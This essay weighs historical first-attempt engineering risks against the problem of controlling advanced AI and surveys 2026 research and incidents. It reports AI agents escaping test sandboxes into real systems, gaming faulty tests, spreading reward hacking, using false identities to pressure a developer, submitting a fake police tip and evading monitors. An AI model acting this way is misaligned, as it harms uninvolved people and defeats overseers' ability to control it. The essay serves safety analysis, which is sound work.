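Only one of the usual examples put everybody at risk. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen, and that the reaction might then spread through the whole atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain how Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin addressed this possibility in a secret 1946 report.

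Their method was to compare heating with cooling. When nitrogen nuclei fuse, they release energy, which heats the air and causes more fusion. But hot air also loses energy, because its electrons give off X-rays that escape through the transparent air around it. The reaction can spread only if it produces energy faster than it loses it. The three men therefore calculated a safety factor at each temperature:

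safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production

If the factor is above 1, the reaction dies out.

Nobody had measured how easily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the report used assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In the most pessimistic case, two nuclei reacted whenever they touched, and every reaction released as much energy as the most energetic one possible. Even then, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6, according to the passage quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*.

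The margin of safety was larger than the factor of 1.6 suggests, because that factor applied at a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees, which no bomb could produce in enough air to sustain a reaction. A reaction could sustain itself only in a ball of air more than 100 metres across, because in a smaller one the fragments from each fusion would escape before heating the air. Heating that much air to such a temperature would take the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of bomb material, even if no energy were wasted, and the first bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

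People disagree about how much of this anyone knew before Trinity, the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Jason Matheny, then director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has said that the calculations showing ignition to be impossible came only after the test. In another common version, Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director, tells the general in charge that the chance is "near zero". The forum post *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* calls this a dramatisation at best.

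Matheny's version is wrong about the order of events. Physicists worked on the problem from 1942. In the early days of the Los Alamos laboratory, they calculated that at about 35 billion degrees the reaction would fall short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60, and that a fission bomb would reach less than a hundredth of that temperature. But he has a point about the quality of the evidence. Wiescher and Langanke note that no one had yet measured the relevant fusion rates, so the physicists could not rule out ignition by experiment. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts.

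Physicists took the measurements in the 1950s, using an accelerator built for this purpose at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. One of them, Alexander Zucker, later recalled that for security reasons nobody had told the team directly why the data mattered. Nitrogen fused less readily than the 1946 report had assumed, so the true safety margin was larger than the calculated one.

Nuclear physicists were much less successful with the Castle Bravo test in March 1954. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, they expected the bomb to release the energy of 6 to 7 million tonnes of TNT, but it released the energy of 15 million. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

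The bomb used a new solid fuel containing two forms of lithium. Its designers wanted lithium-6, which turns into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Most of the lithium was lithium-7, which they expected to be essentially inert, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. But a fast enough neutron can split lithium-7, which also produces tritium. The extra tritium caused more fusion, which released more neutrons, and these split more of the uranium around the fuel. That uranium supplied about 10 million of the 15 million tonnes of yield.

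The Bravo designers wanted the most likely yield, so any reaction they wrongly left out made their answer too low. The ignition report was meant to set a limit on the danger, and its calculations deliberately used pessimistic assumptions wherever the inputs were uncertain. Such a limit can hold even when much is unknown, but it can still fail if somebody overlooks a whole process, as the Bravo designers did. Ord and colleagues warn about this kind of flaw in an argument. The 1946 report's conclusion described its argument as complicated and short of experimental support, and recommended further work.

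### Calculating the chance of losing control

In May 2025 the MIT physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to make a similar safety calculation before they release a superintelligence, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). He and three students call the result the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the bomb project. They define it as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, dev.ua reports.

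Tegmark would like several companies to agree on a method and publish their estimates, which he thinks would create political pressure for safety. His own estimate is 90%. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he says in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*.

The historical model is less reliable than the name suggests. Dev.ua gives Compton's estimate as slightly less than 1 in 3 million. Other accounts give 3 in a million, which is nine times as high. The second figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, which presents it as the highest risk Compton would have accepted. The 1946 report gives a ratio between two rates of energy flow, not a probability. The physicists could calculate both rates because they understood how hot gases behave.

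There is no comparable pair of quantities for a superintelligence. Tegmark and his students had published the study of "Guards" and "Houdinis" the month before, and his 90% is close to the failure rate it predicts in three of its four games. That rate depends on a gap in ability that the researchers chose, so it doesn't measure the risk the way the safety factor measured the risk of ignition.

Even a rough calculation could be useful, because a company would have to state how much risk it would accept and write down its assumptions, which outsiders could then challenge. Compton's supposed limit of 3 in a million would correspond to an expected 24,000 deaths in a world of 8 billion people. That is a lot of risk to impose on people without asking them, and Tegmark's estimate is about 300,000 times higher.

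A company could come closer to the 1946 method by looking for an upper limit on what its AI can do. The ignition report was convincing partly because no bomb could reach the dangerous temperature. Similarly, a company might use assumptions that exaggerate its model's abilities and show that the model still couldn't take over even if it tried. This might work for a weak model, but for a superintelligence the argument would have to be about motives, and nobody knows how to set a reliable limit on those.

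The people who did the calculations in the 1940s also wanted to build the bomb. They seem to have got the answer right, but I would not want AI companies to be the only ones checking their own calculations.

### Two first attempts that worked

Apollo 11 made the first crewed landing on the Moon in July 1969. The engine that had to lift the astronauts off the surface had no backup, and President Nixon's staff had a speech ready in case it failed.

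However, earlier missions had already tested most of what Apollo 11 had to do. Robotic landers had shown that the lunar surface would support a spacecraft. Apollo 8 had taken people around the Moon, Apollo 9 had tested the lander in orbit around the Earth, and Apollo 10 had flown the lander to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface. Only the last part of the descent, the time on the ground and the take-off remained untried.

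Rehearsals on the ground were just as important. Less than two weeks before launch, a flight controller wrongly called off a simulated landing because of an unfamiliar computer alarm. In response, the team wrote down what to do about every alarm of that kind. During the real descent, the overloaded computer raised several of them, and the controllers recognised them and told the crew to continue. The software also helped, because its designers had made it drop less important tasks when overloaded.

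The programme had also learned from a disaster. In January 1967 a fire during a test on the launch pad killed three astronauts. Their deaths were irreversible, but the engineers could try again. NASA redesigned the spacecraft, and later crews flew in a safer capsule.

The James Webb Space Telescope had less room for recovery. It was too large to fit in a rocket unless folded, so it had to unfold in space, on the way to a place 1.5 million kilometres from Earth where no repair crew could reach it. NASA counted 344 single points of failure, meaning parts or steps that could each ruin the mission by failing. All of them worked after the launch in December 2021.

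If each of the 344 had an independent chance p of failing, the chance that all of them would work was (1 − p)^344.

| Chance that each one fails | Chance that all 344 work |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 71% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% |

If each of the 344 parts had worked only 99 times in 100, the telescope would almost certainly have failed. Engineers had to make every part far more reliable than that, and they could because they knew what each one was for and could test most of them separately.

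The engineers who built the James Webb Space Telescope had the time and money to find their mistakes before launch. The sunshield, five layers of thin plastic film about the size of a tennis court, tore during a practice unfolding. In 2018, screws and washers came loose after a test that exposed the spacecraft to very loud noise. NASA repaired the damage, checked other parts for similar problems and postponed the launch. The telescope was more than ten years late and cost about $10 billion.

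I think the delay deserves as much attention as the engineering. NASA could wait until the telescope was ready because no rival was about to launch one that would make it pointless. Apollo had a rival and a deadline but still stopped crewed flights for about 20 months after the fire. AI companies that expect a competitor to overtake them within months will find it much harder to stop for that long.

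### How often first attempts succeed

Individual stories can support almost any conclusion, so it helps to look at larger groups.

| Attempts | Result |
|---|---|
| First orbital rockets of seven young American companies, 2006–2023 | None reached orbit |
| First flights of Atlas V, Delta IV and Vulcan, from established American manufacturers | All three reached orbit |
| First orbital flights with people aboard, for ten types of spacecraft, 1961–2024 | Nine crews survived |
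| NASA's attempts to land a probe on Mars, 1976–2021 | Nine of ten succeeded |

The seven companies are SpaceX, Rocket Lab, Virgin Orbit, Astra, Firefly, ABL and Relativity. The Chinese start-ups i-Space and Galactic Energy were exceptions and reached orbit on their first attempt, as did the American company Blue Origin in 2025, after many years of shorter flights. Experienced rocket builders have also failed on first flights. Europe's Ariane 5 failed in 1996 because software from the slower Ariane 4 couldn't handle the new rocket's speed, and Japan's H3 failed in 2023.

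Roughly half of all missions to Mars have failed, and many of those failures were in the early Soviet programme. NASA's landers have done much better, although several reused a design that had already worked.

The gap between the seven companies and the ten crews is partly deliberate. A new company launching a small rocket with nobody aboard can accept losing it, and a failed flight may be a cheaper way to learn than another year of testing. SpaceX lost three rockets before its fourth reached orbit in 2008. When a failure would kill people, engineers test far more beforehand and usually fly without a crew first. The only crew in the table that died was a single cosmonaut, Vladimir Komarov, on Soyuz 1 in 1967. The Soviet Union launched him even though the earlier flights without a crew had gone badly.

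First attempts at difficult things often succeed, and great care seems to improve the odds. But the two largest groups in the table each had one failure in ten, which would be appalling odds if the failure killed everyone. It is also unclear from the table which row AI belongs in, and the first row suggests failure while the third suggests success. Like the rocket start-ups, the leading AI companies are young and learn by releasing products and repairing them, but the stakes are higher than on any crewed flight.

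### Where the comparison breaks down

Yudkowsky looked for failures that would illustrate his argument, and people who want to show that a first attempt can work tend to cite the moon landing. Neither choice is dishonest, but we can't estimate how often first attempts fail by counting examples chosen to support an argument. Also, no list of examples could include a failure that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it.

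War is a particularly poor guide to the odds that a first attempt will succeed, because one side normally loses however well both have prepared. Germany also had only one try in May 1940, and its plan worked even though it was a gamble that some of its own generals opposed. But war, like the AI problem and unlike space travel, involves an opponent who looks for gaps in the defences.

Nearly all these failures also left people free to try again. NASA sent more probes, physicists corrected their figures for lithium-7, and the Soviet Union refitted its reactors. The failures show how things go wrong when a project gets a single try, but not what happens when humanity gets only one. The possible ignition of the atmosphere is the only case with stakes that high, and we can infer very little about the odds from one success.

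AI developers have some advantages over the people who build spacecraft. They can run the same model thousands of times, copy it exactly, and stop a test halfway through to examine what is happening inside the model. NASA couldn't make repeated test flights to Mars with Mars Observer before the real mission. If the main difficulty were being unable to repeat tests, AI might be easier to secure than a space probe.

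But none of the machines in these cases could reason about its tests. Measuring a valve doesn't stop it leaking, so the valves on Mars Observer would have leaked in a laboratory before the launch just as they did after the loss. Webb's sunshield tore in rehearsal for the same reason. Apollo and Webb succeeded largely because rehearsals could expose faults, but an AI that recognised a rehearsal could hide its faults. This weakens the two best successes as precedents more than it weakens the failures, most of which happened without anything trying to deceive the engineers.

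## What tests and incidents with current AI systems show

Current AI models, unlike a spacecraft's valves, can often tell when they are being tested, which makes their test results harder to interpret. Even when a model isn't hiding anything, a good score can leave out a lot about how it behaves.

### Right once and right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. They built the questions from ones that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

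These models therefore missed about one question in 33 by the easier measure and one in seven by the stricter one. If a model always missed the same few questions, asking again wouldn't lower its score. The drop means that many mistakes depend on the wording or on chance, so developers can't remove them just by listing the questions a model gets wrong. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and don't reveal its worst.

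A model that got each step right 97% of the time would finish a hundred-step job without a mistake only about 5% of the time, if its errors were independent.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. Misreading a picture is a failure of ability that will probably be less common in more capable models, so the results are poor evidence about a superintelligence's motives. They matter more for safeguards built from today's models. A monitor that recognises a dangerous action 97% of the time may miss the same action in a slightly different form, and a hostile AI could keep varying the form until the monitor missed it.

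### When a model suspects a test

Anthropic tests whether its Claude models respect limits by putting them in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with deliberate gaps that a model could use. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The earlier Mythos 5 did so in 39%.

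This is a very large improvement if it carries over to real use. The main reason to doubt that it will is evaluation awareness, an AI's recognition that it is probably being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates new models, tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report.

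Suppose a model considers that possibility in 96% of runs and behaves perfectly in all of them. It could misbehave in more than three-quarters of the other runs and still have an overall misbehavior rate of 3.1%. Nothing suggests that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, and the two figures come from different tests. But a low overall rate can't rule it out, because the runs that matter most are a small share of the total.

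In Anthropic's own measure, an investigator examines the model with interpretability tools, and a judge then scores how much the model's belief that it was being tested affected an actual choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The 43% figure is lower than AISI's 96% partly because a model can wonder whether it is being tested without acting on the thought.

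The LessWrong post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness affected the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The criticism is fair, because showing that the model noticed the test doesn't show that it behaved better as a result. Still, the available figures suggest that some of the improvement is real. Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 36% for awareness, but its sandbox result of 3.3% was almost as good as Mythos 5.2's.

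Developers could estimate the effect by running two versions of each scenario, one with obvious signs of a test and one without, and comparing the results. This works only if the second version is convincing. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), and one inconsistency in a simulated tool's replies can reveal the test.

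If tests can't be trusted, one alternative is to monitor models while they work. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Their AISI report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, is also the source of the 96% figure.

One such property is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which gives a monitor something to read. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got past about six minutes. Forty minutes of thought allows much more planning than six, which is probably only enough for a simple plan.

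In another experiment, AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model's safeguards were switched off, and the 45% excludes runs in which it refused to try, which were 64% of all its runs. If it refused as often in that sandbox as it did overall, about 16% of all runs there ended in an undetected escape.

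The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI concludes that monitoring is still useful, especially against behaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. However, it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### What agents pick up from one another

A common-cause failure can come from a flaw that several safeguards shared from the start, or from one that agents acquired while working together.

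*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The experiments studied reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to trick the test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly.

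Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could see their teammates' submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted them. The cheating rate was 94% among agents who saw that the check had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% among those who saw only honest work.

In one experiment, catching cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which would normally count as excellent monitoring, but the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them went on to cheat. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected work would stop the spread.

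Warnings from an honest agent worked well if they came early enough. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the earlier cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when it showed that the cheat had been accepted. The agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission. Even without a cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

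Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When the networks moved on to a new problem, though, every agent followed the rule.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even when it could see an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 of those cases. Most of the evidence comes from a single OpenAI model, all the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results are still a problem for plans to have many copies of one model check one another, because a single accepted violation can change how the other copies behave.

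Teams of AI agents can also become less safe without any agent cheating. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 a patient, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

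A single agent running on Claude Mythos Preview leaned towards safety. A team of nine agents running on the same model, one manager and eight programmers, wrote programs that caught a smaller share of sepsis cases, by 59 percentage points on average. The gap was around 35 points for two slightly older models and 5 points or less for two others.

The researchers traced much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they less often discovered that it missed sick patients. When they did, they were less likely to try to fix it. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task. They accounted for much less in a second task, in which the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation.

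Neither having the agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down what the whole system had to do to be safe, and to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. This brought most teams close to the standard of a single agent. The remedy takes little effort and would be familiar to any human organisation, but it relies on the safety lead having safety as its goal, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested it only on Claude models.

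### Agents that reached real systems

In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken out of a test environment during a security evaluation and entered systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the solution to the test, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

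A few days later, on 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its own security tests. Anthropic reported that it stopped all such tests the same day, after finding cases in which Claude might have reached the internet. According to Forkast, Anthropic found six runs out of 141,006 in which models had entered real systems or tried to. The earliest was in April and went unnoticed for about three months.

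The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the environment connected, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that one model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was a real organisation, while others continued.

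Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. This figure doesn't measure how often these models attack real systems when they have the chance, because a run in a properly closed sandbox can't produce an incident however badly the model behaves.

Anthropic at first called the events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* reports that by the end of August the company had also identified two possible faults in the models, motivated reasoning and recklessness about causing harm while pursuing a task. In motivated reasoning, a model explains away evidence against a conclusion it has already reached.

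Anthropic admitted that it shouldn't have relied on a single layer of defence. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program it added that detects escape attempts as they happen, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A later search of 481 million transcripts brought the number of incidents to four, all in tests built by the same outside contractor, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that the contractor had made the same mistake with OpenAI's models, which also attacked a real target. The two competing laboratories had therefore both been relying on this contractor's settings.

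Anthropic also looked for causes in its training methods. A review that began in April found problems in more than a tenth of the training environments in use, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating, which is known as reward hacking. Its researchers then deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed this. In simulations, the model behaved more dangerously than it had before that training, trying to escape from sandboxes, attack outside systems and rewrite its own reward function. Anthropic concluded that a lot of reward hacking in training can teach a model to take harmful steps to finish a task, though it doesn't think this is the only cause of such behaviour.

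Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its agents had hacked into another organisation's systems, reports Egan, in *Godfather of AI*.

AISI, which exists partly to catch this kind of behaviour, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. Its investigators found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, nearly all by Mythos 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The institute had switched off the companies' usual filters to measure what the models could do. In the worst case, Mythos 5 used false identities to press a real software developer, uninvolved in the test, to accept harmful code, but the developer refused. A security alert led staff to the problem, and they shut down the runs within about an hour. AISI published a detailed account within a week and began adding live monitoring and tighter network controls.

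Mythos 5 had gone back and forth about whether its surroundings were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations to find out why it went ahead. The model often decided that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Telling it that the target was a real person unconnected with the test did not make it attack less often, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

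In this case, the model may have behaved worse because it had persuaded itself that nothing was real, whereas the usual worry is that a model which suspects a test will behave too well. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model's reasoning calls the situation simulated. A model that confuses simulation and reality in a test may also confuse them in use.

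### A false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported more cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Most involved working around an obstacle instead of stopping, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. For example, one research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model went to the real site and submitted the real form.

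In the best-known case, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page asked the public for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model submitted a message implying that the sender had seen someone matching the description, although the page didn't describe a suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was making up sample content rather than trying to deceive anyone. The police system marked the message as spam, and no investigator acted on it.

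An Anthropic AI model sent a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

| Incident | When it happened | When people found it | How they found it |
|---|---|---|---|
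| Anthropic's security tests | From April | 23 July | By reviewing old transcripts |
| AISI's security tests | 25–28 July | Around 28 July | Through a security alert |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | By reviewing more old transcripts |

The difference between days and months seems to have depended mainly on whether monitoring was running at the time. Reading transcripts afterwards is a good way to learn from survivable mistakes, but it can't prevent a fatal one.

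Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could show that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It also began repairing or removing training environments that rewarded models for getting around restrictions. Its new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases when engineers replayed them, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. This was a sensible check, but it covered only cases the engineers already knew about.

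### Practice, or a warning

This record offers a lot of support to people who expect trial and error to work. Nobody permanently lost control of anything. Developers stopped the tests, told the affected organisations and changed their methods, and in at least one case they found a likely cause in the training. The attempt on the software developer fits the period of clumsy deception that Sam Marks predicted. The fall from 39% to 3.1% in Anthropic's sandbox test suggests that training can greatly change this kind of behaviour from one model to the next.

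The same events also look like a list of failed safeguards. A sandbox was open for months while its owners believed it was closed. AISI ran its tests without adequate live monitoring only days after OpenAI had publicly shown what could go wrong. Anthropic reports substantial progress on an older set of tests, in which models resorted to blackmail, but its researchers have since described four new kinds of failure, including altering records and hiding a change to some code. People are learning from these failures, but if each repair is followed by a new problem, it isn't clear that they are catching up.

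That leaves open the dispute about whether people will learn enough. Developers recovered because they could read the transcripts, stop the runs and retrain the models, and in some cases because an outsider intervened, such as the developer who turned down the harmful code. A superintelligence able to overpower humanity could prevent all of these responses. The successful repairs are evidence that companies fix faults they can see in systems that can't prevent the repair.

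The failures are also weak evidence that a superintelligence would turn against people. Goertzel, who once proposed the AI Nanny, told CNN that the models were "not evil" but amoral, and were just trying to complete their goals. An agent that breaks into a computer to find a test answer has shown that it will ignore a rule to finish a task, and a much more capable agent with the same habit could do enormous damage. But ignoring a rule to finish a task is different from waiting for a chance to pursue an aim of its own, and these incidents could hardly have revealed an AI that was doing that.

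The tests also show no steady trend from one model to the next. When AISI measured how often five models cheated in security tests, the rates ranged from 7.8% to 14.1%, with no clear link to ability, and the institute concluded that training methods mattered a great deal. Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study by Srinivasan and colleagues, had the largest gap between team and single agent in the sepsis task and the smallest in the news task, at 3 points. So bad behaviour doesn't automatically grow with ability, which is encouraging, but it also means that developers can't predict the next model's behaviour by extrapolating from the last few.

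The number of reported incidents is also not a reliable measure of whether models are becoming safer. Suppose models cause 100 incidents in each of two years. If people find 50 in the first year but only 10 in the second, because the models have become better at avoiding notice, reports fall by 80% even though the number of incidents hasn't changed. The large number of disclosures in 2026 may equally mean that companies had begun to look harder.

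Developers can get better evidence by checking whether a fix also works on failures that its designers didn't know about. They could keep some test scenarios secret from the teams that train the models and build the monitors, then see whether the next model passes them. Success over several generations of models would be a good reason to trust the methods with a somewhat more capable system, but it wouldn't show how a system would behave if it had a real chance to take over.

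## What experts believe and why many call the control problem unsolved

No test can yet show how an AI would behave if it had a real chance to take over, so people making decisions about superintelligence rely partly on expert judgement, which varies enormously. Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99% (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*), while some skilled forecasters put it well below 1%.

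### Surveys and forecasts

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published in leading AI venues. One of several versions of the question about extinction asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some of them gave very high probabilities. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

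The organisers ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described the results as coming soon. People often cite the 2023 answers, although AI has changed a great deal since then.

People who work on AI safety give higher numbers. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* collected answers in February 2026 from 59 people who were about to attend a summit on existential risk. They answered the question "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and all of them ranged from 5% to 95%.

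In May and June 2026, a standing panel of AI experts considered a different kind of catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their median estimates for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by then.

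| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

AI already does more than assist in some fields, such as mathematics, so the rapid row is probably the more useful one.

The same experts gave a 62% chance of a smaller disaster by 2050, in which an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 70%. Most of these people therefore expect a serious failure that humanity survives.

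A survey about worries instead of probabilities gives a different impression. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* and included the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Existential risk was not the main answer, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* But a researcher can worry most about disinformation, which is already here, and still think there is a 5% chance of extinction.

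A small survey from October 2026 suggests that many researchers hold both views. The technology site Cybernews questioned 103 of them, according to Playtech's Romanian-language article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. While 37.9% chose human misuse as the greatest danger of the next ten years, 20.4% chose misaligned AI. Yet 63.7% found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

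### What the percentages leave out

These numbers depend heavily on who answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience an adapted version of the 2023 question. The median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. People who are already worried are more likely to attend such an event and to make a career of AI safety. A commenter on the safety leaders' survey complained that its organisers had invited people with similar views and given them memos to read by the central figures in that camp. The organisers accepted that the group was selected but thought the memos had less influence than the commenter supposed.

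Surveying AI researchers in general avoids some of this bias, but many of them have never studied the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the main reasons for expecting an AI to resist being switched off. The experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent.

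Respondents also interpret the questions differently. One of the safety leaders put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant risk of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

An expert's probability of catastrophe is also weak evidence of whether they think control is achievable. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance that anyone builds a superintelligence this century, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if they do. A second expert is certain that someone will build one but gives only a 5% chance of catastrophe. Both will answer 5%, although the first thinks a superintelligence would be ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe.

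The Forecasting Research Institute removed part of this ambiguity by holding the pace of progress fixed. But its definition of catastrophe includes disasters from which people could recover, and leaves out a takeover in which most people survive under an AI they can't remove. The 10% figure is therefore not an estimate of irreversible failure.

Even careful organisers can misreport such results. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's first report on the panel, presented an answer as a probability when the question had asked panellists to predict other people's judgements. The institute corrected the report after forum readers spotted the error.

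The greatest difficulty is that nobody has a track record of predicting AI takeovers, because none has ever happened. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled soon enough to score. Surveys are good evidence that informed people take the risk seriously and disagree about its size, but poor evidence of how large it is.

### Where optimists and pessimists part

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes months of discussion among 22 people, some concerned about AI risk and others sceptical. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The discussions hardly brought the two groups closer, which suggests that they didn't disagree simply because some of them had missed an argument.

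In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first released in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for the exact steps at which such arguments diverge. They used language models to extract arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast, which has featured interviews with many leading researchers since 2018. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, paired each optimistic one with each pessimistic one, and had the models identify where the reasoning conflicted. They counted a disagreement as a root if it would remain after the speakers had settled the others.

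| Kind of disagreement | Example | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | Could many well-behaved AIs make a catastrophic failure recoverable? | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace? | 25.7% | 10.7% |
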